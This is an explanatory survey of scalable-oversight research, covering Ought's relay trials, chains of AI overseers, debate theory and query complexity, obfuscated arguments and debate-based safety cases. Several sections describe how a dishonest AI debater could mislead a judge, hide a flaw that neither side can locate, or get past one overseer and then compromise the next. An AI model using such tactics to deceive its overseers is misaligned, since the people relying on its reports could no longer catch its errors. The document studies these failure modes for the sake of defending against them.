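Ought tested whether people can solve problems in small, separate pieces. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a trial from September to November 2018 in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. The groups solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

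One player recalled opening ten-page documents that gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. Players made progress more easily when somebody had isolated a self-contained task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write without understanding the rest. An organiser later said the trial hadn't settled much, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results.

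Ought then switched from producing answers to judging them, partly because interesting tasks had required extremely large trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment with long reviews of music albums. A judge chose between two answers to a question, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Two experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to make the judge pick a wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review.

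Each question from the judge also received two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. If every judge asked all six questions, a tree with four levels would need 259 judges. One real tree had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after more than two months. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. It also began giving the same subtask to several people and counting their votes, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or the text.

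Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that emerged suited only the rules of the game or the album reviews. In a later experiment, participants judged short arguments one step at a time. They caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer. The judges in the album experiment were also far from secure by Christiano's standard, since 650 characters of English contain several hundred bits.

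Models were soon used for some of the positions in the tree. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, which describes a version of GPT-3 that summarised short passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could rate a single step without having read the book. About 5 per cent of its whole-book summaries were as good as those written by people, but many of the others read more like lists of events.

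*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies a chain of AI overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. It measures strength with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final AI is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

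| Oversight game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances are even lower for stronger AIs. Adding more steps to the chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each have an 85 per cent chance of success will all succeed only 52 per cent of the time. A failed step is also worse than an arithmetic mistake, because the AI that got past its overseer now checks the next one. A vote among several copies of that AI wouldn't help if they all had the same goal.

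## Debate and the number of bits a judge must read

A debate follows only one branch of a problem, whereas a tree of overseers needs someone to work on every branch. Two AIs that disagree narrow their dispute step by step, and the judge checks only the final point in dispute. Researchers have worked out how few bits the judge has to read.

### The original proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AIs. Two AIs receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

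Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The AIs don't list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. An AI that switches to Hawaii halfway through concedes that its first answer was wrong, and loses.

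The AIs learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs have done to master chess and Go. The proposal works only if lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead the AIs to it. A trained AI can then answer questions without a debate each time. People don't have to judge every training debate either, because a model can learn to predict their verdicts.

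An overseer can also hold a debate about a single proposal. If the proposal is too long for the judge to read, the AIs can show the judge the parts that matter. This works only if the AIs cannot fake what they show, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads, for example, is not useful if the judge cannot see the coin.

An AI may also say that a question is too hard to settle, but it has to justify this. Suppose two AIs debate who would win a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. If one AI claims that the game would go on too long for anyone to tell, it has to avoid losing for 100 moves while its opponent tries to win.

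### How one path can settle a huge question

Suppose an AI claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. To avoid testing every number, the judge requires the AI to say how many of those primes are below 512. If it gives the correct number, 97, it is claiming 76 for the upper half, which is one too many. If it says 98, the count for the lower half is wrong. Whatever it says, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the other AI points to that half.

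The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds the two AIs disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. An AI that gives the correct count every time cannot lose, because its opponent can never point to a half with a wrong count. A debate about how many primes there are below 2^64, a range of more than 18 quintillion numbers, would take only 64 rounds.

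The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. Suppose the entire state of a computer fits in 1,000 bits, so it has at most 2^1000 possible states. A computation that returns to an earlier state never ends, so one that finishes takes at most 2^1000 steps. One AI states what the memory contains halfway through, the other says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After at most 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

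This is why debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the memory. Debates of polynomial length cannot decide questions outside PSPACE, because a program can work out who would win by trying every possible debate one at a time, reusing the same memory.

Irving and colleagues state the result in logical notation. Let q be the question, and let H be a polynomial-time program in the judge's place. The correct answer is yes if

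∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means that the AI arguing for yes can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever statement x₁ the other AI replies with, it can respond with a statement x₂, and so on until H accepts. With a single statement and no reply, the formula describes NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it describes PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea of alternating moves to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

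The theorem assumes perfect play. In the 1,000-bit example, the first AI must be able to say what the memory contains after 2^999 steps, which no real computer could work out by running the steps one at a time.

### A first test with pictures

Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels of the pen strokes. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing the strokes to the judge one pixel at a time.

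| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate in which the liar can change its answer | Debate in which the liar must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer at the start helped a great deal. Most of the lies that still worked passed off other digits as 8 or 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest program could have shown that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

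The programs chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether AIs can learn to debate. It also did not involve language, unlike later experiments such as those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where people and weaker language models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

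### One wrong sum among 4,095

The 4,096-line budget allows an even shorter check, called cross-examination. One AI, the proposer, claims that the total is under the limit and writes down the running total after each of the 4,095 additions. The other AI, the challenger, names one addition. The judge reads the running total before it, the amount added and the running total after it, and checks that the sum is right. The amount comes from the supplier's quotation, which the proposer cannot alter.

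Twelve bits have 4,096 possible combinations, so the challenger has one left over, which it can use to say that the final total is above the limit. If the amounts and totals are 64-bit numbers, the judge reads at most 12 + 3 × 64 = 204 bits, while the table of amounts contains 262,144 bits.

If the true total is under the limit, an honest proposer writes 4,095 correct sums and a final total that passes, so the challenger cannot name anything that will fail. If the true total is over the limit, either the final total is too high or at least one of the sums is wrong. The challenger can find the mistake by doing the additions itself. Unlike random spot checks, this method always catches a single large understatement, because the challenger knows where it is.

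The proposer has to write down all the totals before the challenger chooses one to dispute. Otherwise it could adjust the totals around the disputed one to make them look right, much as the liar in the image game did better when it could change its answer. The challenger must also want to win. If it preferred the budget to pass, it could point to a correct sum, and the judge would approve a false total.

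Some budgets need human judgement on each line. Suppose the proposer also claims that all 4,096 quotations are reasonable. The challenger names the one it thinks the judge is most likely to reject, and the judge reads it. That quotation may contain thousands of bits, but the judge makes only one judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is also enough for much more complicated computations of any length.

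"Cross-examination" originally referred to a more powerful technique from 2020, in which a debater can question copies of its opponent that cannot communicate with one another. This exposes answers that shift with the argument. For example, an AI might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". It can defend either count by including 5 in that half. If a copy has already said which half 5 belongs to, the other debater can attack the count for the other half. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that this technique extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions with exponentially long certificates.

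### Debate query complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how few bits a judge can read and still reach the correct verdict. They write a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input as a function f, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. One AI argues for 1 and the other for 0. The AIs take turns writing bits for an agreed number of rounds to produce a transcript. The judge then reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can choose each bit based on the values of those already read.

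The debate decides f if, for every input, the AI on the correct side can force the correct verdict whatever its opponent writes. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge must read in any debate that decides f. The transcript can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads count.

The upper bounds depend on how f can be computed by a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

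The bound based on depth is DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1. Suppose a plan needs deliveries to two clinics, each with two possible suppliers. The plan works if each clinic has at least one available supplier. The AI that says the plan will fail names a clinic that it claims has no available supplier. The AI that says the plan will work names a supplier for that clinic. The judge reads these two choices and checks whether that supplier is available, which takes three bits instead of the four needed to check every supplier.

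The saving grows quickly with the number of levels. If "and" and "or" alternate over ten levels, there are 1,024 facts at the bottom, but the judge reads only ten choices and one fact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this method from Karchmer and Wigderson's game, which relates the depth of circuits to communication between two people.

Some circuits are deep but fairly small, and for these cross-examination works much better. It gives the bound

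DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

In the proof, the proposer claims that f is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. The challenger names a gate, which takes log₂(size) bits. The judge reads the output the proposer wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which takes three more bits. The challenger wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if the gate is the last one and its output is 1. Otherwise the proposer wins.

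If f is 0, an honest proposer writes only correct values and the challenger cannot win. If f is 1, the proposer must either write 1 for the last gate, which contradicts its claim, or write a false value somewhere. If it writes a false value, the challenger follows the circuit from the inputs to the first gate with one. Both inputs to that gate are correct, so the judge will see that the output doesn't follow from them.

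For a million-bit input and a circuit with a trillion gates and a depth of a million, the depth bound is 1,000,001 bits and the size bound is 43 bits.

This method further reduces how much the judge must read to check the budget. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes about five gates per binary digit, so the 4,095 additions take about 1.3 million gates. The challenger can name any gate with 21 bits, and the judge reads three more bits. The table compares this with the other ways of checking the total.

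| Method | Bits the proposer writes | Bits the judge reads, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The judge adds all the amounts alone | 0 | 262,144 |
| Halving, as with the prime numbers | 832 | 908 |
| Cross-examination of the running totals | 262,080 | 204 |
| Cross-examination of every gate | About 1.3 million | 24 |

The two cross-examinations save the judge time by making the AIs write far more. This is usually worthwhile, since an AI can do 4,095 additions in a moment. But the judge in the last row sees only three bits from somewhere in the middle of an addition, and a person can't learn anything about the budget from them. A person might prefer to read 204 bits and see amounts of money.

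### Why the judge cannot read much less

The judge's first query is fixed, but the second can depend on the first answer, so there are two possible second queries. There are four possible third queries, and so on. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 different places. If f depends on all n bits of the input, each of them must be among those places. Otherwise, changing a bit that the judge never reads could change the correct answer but not the verdict. So ℓ must be greater than log₂ n.

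Any of the budget's 262,144 bits could push the total over the limit, so the judge must be able to read any of them. Across all possible sequences of answers, 18 queries can reach only 262,143 different bits, one too few, so the judge needs at least 19. The gate-by-gate check reads 24, at most five more than the minimum.

Randomness only slightly reduces the number of bits a judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on every input bit, a judge who chooses queries at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits in the worst case. For a million-bit input, this minimum is about 17 bits, compared with 20 without randomness.

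The proof uses two inputs that differ in one bit but have different correct answers. Each AI debates as it honestly would on the input for which it is right. The resulting transcript could come from an honest debater on either input, so a judge who doesn't look at the differing bit cannot tell which input is the real one. There is such a pair for every bit. With fewer than log₂ n − 3 queries, any fixed method of choosing them reaches less than an eighth of the bits. The judge has to guess in the other cases and gets half of them wrong, for an error rate of at least 7/16. Choosing randomly between fixed methods cannot bring the average error rate below that.

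This result seems to conflict with older work. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that for any question in PSPACE, a judge who uses randomness needs to read only a constant number of bits of a debate between two opponents, however long the question is. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* showed how to make these debates much shorter.

The older result lets the voter's judge read the whole question and counts only the bits of the debate that the judge reads, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits of the question. The older result is useful when the question is short and the argument is long. It would not save an overseer from reading the budget, because the 4,096 amounts are part of the question.

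### Cross-examining the judge

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues connects the judge's reading to the power of debate:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The right-hand side contains the questions for which a judge needs to read at most a constant times log n bits. PSPACE/poly is a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which programs also receive a polynomial-length advice string that can depend only on the question's length.

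To prove one direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate and a judge who may have to read all of it. The judge runs in polynomial time, so the judge's procedure can be written as a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, m. After the debate, the proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one. A new judge then checks only that gate, by reading log₂ m + 3 bits.

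Repeating the cross-examination with the new judge would not further reduce the number of bits read. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit with about 2^ℓ gates, so another cross-examination could raise the number to ℓ + 3.

The other direction starts with a judge who reads at most a · log₂ n bits for some constant a. This judge can look at fewer than n^a places. The AIs can skip any round in which the judge would never look at either AI's bit, because an honest AI can imagine one possible move by its opponent and carry on from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of which bit the judge reads after each possible series of answers is short enough to serve as the advice.

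The theorem implies that whenever a polynomial-time judge can decide a question by debate, some debate exists in which the judge reads very little. In theory, then, an overseer doesn't have to give up difficult questions to save reading time.

### Is 20 bits enough for a million?

A judge needs at least 20 queries to answer a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input. The upper bound comes from the size of the judge's circuit, which varies from problem to problem. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore do not support their conclusion that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this size, however complex the problem is.

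| Gates in the judge's circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Upper bound on bits read |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n¹⁰ | 203 |

The theorem covers all these circuits because they have polynomial size. The notation O(log n) omits the exponent, and no single exponent is enough for every problem in PSPACE. No bound of this form exists for questions outside PSPACE/poly.

Suppose the AIs use halving to debate a computation that needs a million bits of memory. There may be a million rounds, each with a million-bit description of the memory, so the transcript can contain a trillion bits. If the judge's circuit has a gate for each of those bits, the upper bound on the number of bits the judge must read is already 43.

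Even so, 63 bits is only about eight characters of text, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. The AIs have to do far more work than the judge. With a circuit of n³ gates, the proposer has to write 10^18 values, which would take about 32 years at a billion values a second.

A cleverer debate might bring the number of bits the judge must read back down to about 20, at least for problems that computers can solve quickly, and proving otherwise would be very hard. If someone proved that a particular problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, or 26 for a million-bit input, the size bound would imply that any circuit for this problem needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is only about 5n, so the proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

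### What the theorems assume

The AIs in these theorems know exactly how the judge decides, and the proposer needs this knowledge to write down the judge's gates. No one can write down a person's judgement this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a large language model whose workings are equally opaque. A person can still check the last step, as with the budget, if everyone has agreed on a written procedure for the rest.

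*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that don't know the judge's procedure in advance. In each round, the AIs receive a new question, propose an answer, debate it and hear the verdict, but they never learn the correct answer. For some problems, AIs that oppose each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while AIs that cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating AIs choose their arguments to find out as much as possible about how the judge decides. A debate that works perfectly with a known judge may therefore be a poor way to train AIs that still have to learn what the judge will accept.

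The theorems also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Debate at least gives the judge few opportunities to make one. A 1 per cent error rate was enough to make the tree of 585 overseers unreliable, but at the same rate a judge who checks a single addition is right 99 per cent of the time, and a majority of three independent judges is right 99.97 per cent of the time.

But the verdict depends on that one check, so a dishonest AI has an incentive to steer the dispute towards a step that people tend to misjudge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI says that Lemma 23.8 is wrong and the other says that it follows from Theorem 14.2. The judge may not understand most of the words in either, so the AIs have to keep arguing until they reach a step that the judge can follow. Lechner and colleagues also found problems on which a few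 wrong verdicts during training lead to many more wrong answers.

The theorems on debate query complexity place no limit on the AIs' computing power. The lack of a limit hardly matters for the budget, where the challenger only has to repeat 4,095 additions, but it matters a great deal for a computation with 2^1000 steps. Lechner and colleagues doubt that AIs will ever solve the hardest cases of such problems, since an AI is still a physical computer. They expect its advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world. An AI with limited computing power may know that its opponent's conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step.

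## When neither debater can find the flaw

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they held debates between people. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials in which two people who understood a physics puzzle took the place of the AIs. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. A judge who found the puzzle confusing then had to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

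### Debates about physics puzzles

One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) At first, the debaters exchanged free text, and online workers judged the debates in a hurry. But the debates were still unreliable when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore introduced stricter rules. Each debater made a few claims in at most 250 characters, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim.

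Such short claims were often ambiguous. A dishonest debater could argue that an iceberg sinks lower when air escapes from it, so its displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the ice only takes up room that the air took up before. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. Cross-examination helped because a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the later rounds would have to choose one meaning.

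These rules didn't stop one kind of dishonest argument. Beth Barnes found an early example while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for a difference using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

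In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and the judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest argument. Careless reading probably doesn't explain the judges' failure, because they accepted only judges who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. But they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so a better opponent might have found some.

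### How to hide a flaw from both sides

A computer can quickly prove that a 2,048-bit number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors if it is the product of two large primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It splits the range where the smaller factor must lie into two parts that are equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't reliably say which one unless it can factor the number.

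So the honest debater guesses, and its opponent splits the chosen part again. After 30 rounds, the chance that every guess was right is less than one in a billion. The judge will therefore almost certainly check a range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so failing to find a factor doesn't show that the number is prime. But the same trick works on other questions, where it is harder to expose.

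In formal logic, a debater can defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. Neither debater needs to know which claim is wrong. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way with a new statement. After 20 levels of splitting, the argument rests on 1,048,576 claims, of which exactly one is false.

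### A delivery plan that fails in one case

Suppose an AI plans 40 deliveries of vaccine. Any delivery may run late, and a fixed rule determines how the vans adjust. The AI claims that no vaccine will spoil, whichever deliveries are late. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of late and on-time deliveries, and the plan fails in one of them. Both debaters have learned from thousands of past schedules that a schedule this tight always fails in some combination, but neither knows which. Simulating one combination takes a millisecond, so simulating all of them would take 35 years.

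The proposer divides its claim into two claims, that the plan works whenever the first delivery is on time and that it works whenever the first delivery is late. Together these imply the original claim, so the challenger has to attack one of them, and it can only guess which. The proposer then divides the claim under attack according to whether the second delivery is late, and so on.

| Rounds | Combinations still in dispute | Chance that the bad one is among them |
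|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion | Certain |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 in a million |
| 40 | 1 | About 1 in 1.1 trillion |

After 20 rounds, the challenger would need less than 18 minutes to simulate every combination still in dispute. But by then the bad combination is almost certainly in a part the challenger didn't choose. After 40 rounds, the judge works through a single combination, finds that the vaccine arrives in good condition, and approves the plan.

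The challenger can truthfully say there is a flaw somewhere. But if the judge let the challenger win for saying this, a dishonest challenger could say the same thing to defeat a plan that works in all 1.1 trillion combinations. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both debates. One AI says a complicated argument is sound, the other says it contains a mistake but can't locate it, and everything the judge checks is fine.

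Random checks don't help either, because the judge would have to check half the combinations for an even chance of finding the bad one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

The challenger could also explain why it expects a failure, but its reason is a pattern it has learned from thousands of schedules that the judge hasn't seen. The proposer can deny that the pattern exists. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

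An honest proposer with a good plan can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an argument in which any flaw would be easy to find. For example, it might show that every van carries enough ice to last through the longest possible delay. But some good plans may have no such argument. In the physics debates, even honest arguments grew to dozens of claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

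Amplification has the same problem, because a tree of overseers may break a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Someone who sees only the final answer may not notice.

One remedy is to make both AIs write out their whole arguments before anyone chooses what to dispute. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. If the AIs have polynomial time, this requirement reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness and occasionally make a mistake.

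### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a theory of such debates in 2023 and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2024. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest AI must be able to win in polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited time. The verifier must do far less work than the AIs and ask people only a few questions.

Completeness here requires an honest proposer to get a correct claim accepted with probability above one half, whatever the challenger does. Soundness requires an honest challenger to keep the probability of accepting a false claim below one half, whatever the proposer does. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict then makes mistakes as rare as the overseer likes.

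Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher instructs the AI to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Most of these steps are routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement.

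The deterministic protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. In the version with cross-examination, the proposer writes down every step of the review, the challenger names one, and the verifier asks a person only if that step needs judgement. The debate therefore needs at most one human judgement, whether the review covers 20 studies or 20,000.

The other deterministic protocol uses repeated halving. The verifier must read a description of the computer's memory in every round but never needs the full transcript.

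The table lists the theorems without constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of a question a person is asked. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements.

| Protocol | Time for an honest AI | Time for the verifier | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed judgements | T log T | S log T | Constant |
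| Cross-examination, fixed judgements | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination, variable judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The AI may also devise the instructions itself. It then writes a plan, justifies each step and carries the plan out, and the challenger may dispute any part of this. This takes essentially the same amount of communication and computation, not counting the time the AI spent finding the plan.

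### When people answer differently

The stochastic protocol, in the last row, allows for people who disagree with each other or change their minds. The proposer claims that following the instructions would give a yes with probability at least two thirds. If the claim is false, that probability is below one third.

At each step that needs judgement, the proposer states how likely people are to say yes. Suppose it says that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. The debate needs a definite answer to continue, so the two AIs draw one at random with that probability. If the proposer drew it alone, it could report honest probabilities and still pick whichever answer suited it. So each AI picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part of the sum. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which becomes 0.3. Because 0.3 is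 below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one AI chose its number randomly.

The challenger can stop the debate at any step if it thinks the proposer has misstated the probability that a person would answer yes to a question. The verifier then puts that question to people many times. If the share who say yes is close enough to the proposer's figure, the proposer wins; otherwise, the challenger wins. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last step determines the verdict. An honest AI wins with a probability of at least 3/5, so getting the right verdict 95 per cent of the time takes about 65 debates, with the majority verdict as the result.

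This protocol could fail if many tiny lies added up to a large one. Suppose the instructions say to approve a budget only if a person finds all 1,000 quotations reasonable, and each has a 99.8 per cent chance of passing. The budget then has a 14 per cent chance of approval. If the proposer claims 99.98 per cent for each quotation, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The challenger can stop the debate at any quotation, but the verifier would need about 1,500 judgements of that quotation for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one "no", which is more than the 1,000 needed to judge every quotation once.

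The theorem therefore requires the computation to be stable. If each person's probability of saying yes to any question changes by at most ε, the probability that the final answer is yes must change by less than K times ε. In the example, a change of 0.18 percentage points at each step moved the result by 68 points, so K is at least 380. If the budget needed only a majority of its quotations to be reasonable, and each had an 80 per cent chance of passing, the proposer would have to misstate every probability by about 30 points to overturn the result, so K would be about 3.

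K grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, but the protocol saves human judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of that number. The protocol is most useful when K stays the same however long the computation is.

Even then, the constant can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol allots about 20 million judgements to the disputed step, because the verifier has to detect errors of about 1/600 in a stated probability. At ten seconds each, those judgements would take nearly 28 years of full-time work. Asking people about every study in the caffeine review would take less work. With these constants, the protocol saves effort only on tasks that would otherwise take more than about 20 million judgements.

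A machine-checked version of the theorem, written in Lean, uses different constants. Irving (2023) announced that version in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

### What the AIs must be able to write down

A longer computation means more work for the AIs, but the number of human judgements can stay constant because the challenger searches for flaws and the verifier checks only a single step. After training, the AIs can debate without human feedback, and the overseer trusts the proposer's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw.

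This works only if the honest AI can produce a transcript of the computation that people could, in principle, have checked in full. An AI that recognises a bad schedule from experience has to turn that intuition into steps people can judge, and those steps may be nothing like how it reached its conclusion.

Writing out the whole argument can take a lot of work. If each claim depends on q subclaims and the argument is d levels deep, there can be q^d claims at the bottom. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that doubly-efficient debate requires work on the order of q^d, whereas recursive debate explores only one path. The table shows the difference when every claim depends on eight others.

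| Depth | Subclaims along one path | Claims at the bottom of the full argument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.07 billion |
| 20 | 160 | 1.15 × 10^18 |

For software, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would explain only the parts that the challenger questioned.

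Doubly-efficient debate would expose the faulty vaccine plan, because the proposer would have to write down the result for all 1.1 trillion combinations and the challenger could check them all. With 1,000 processors, each AI would need about 13 days. With 100 deliveries instead of 40, there would be about 10^30 combinations, and neither AI could finish. An overseer who insisted on a full transcript would then have to reject even a true claim, unless the proposer found a shorter argument.

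This kind of debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding arguments too long to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ask whether an intermediate method could cover more arguments, and in their conference slides they list obfuscated arguments as a problem for future work.

They also acknowledge that their model may overestimate the AIs' skill, since it assumes that the AIs can predict human judgements very accurately. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. The theorems partly address this objection, because an honest AI can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but they guarantee nothing if both AIs are dishonest.

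### A safety case that needs a solution

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI trained by debate to do research inside an AI company. The AI would work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper. The company would then reset the data centre.

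The sketch makes four main claims. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small, known fraction of the time. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising during use. And the AI can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. To support that claim, UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge on every branch. This procedure would take far too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to reach the same answers. If an AI can win with an obfuscated argument, the two may disagree, because the full procedure would reach the flawed step and the debate might not. Continued training would then make the problem worse by rewarding the AI for such arguments.

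UK AISI therefore assumes that the company has a debate protocol that avoids the problem, and asks for a proof that it does. It hoped to use prover-estimator debate, in which one AI makes subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities, but this protocol needs its own stability assumption. UK AISI's diagram of the safety case has a blank box for evidence of stability. For unstable questions, the protocol would return no answer, which UK AISI considered safe but not useful.

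UK AISI didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. It also listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted, since most debate experiments had used simple protocols with few levels of argument. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they think the problem is more than theoretical because it arose naturally in the trials with people. They think AIs in training are likely to drift towards such arguments in some settings.

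## Arguments that survive small errors

If one quotation in a hundred is unreasonable, an overseer who reads 300 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the budget has 4,096 lines or four million. In general, if a fraction ε of the entries is wrong, q random checks miss all the wrong ones with probability (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). About 3/ε checks bring this probability down to 5 per cent.

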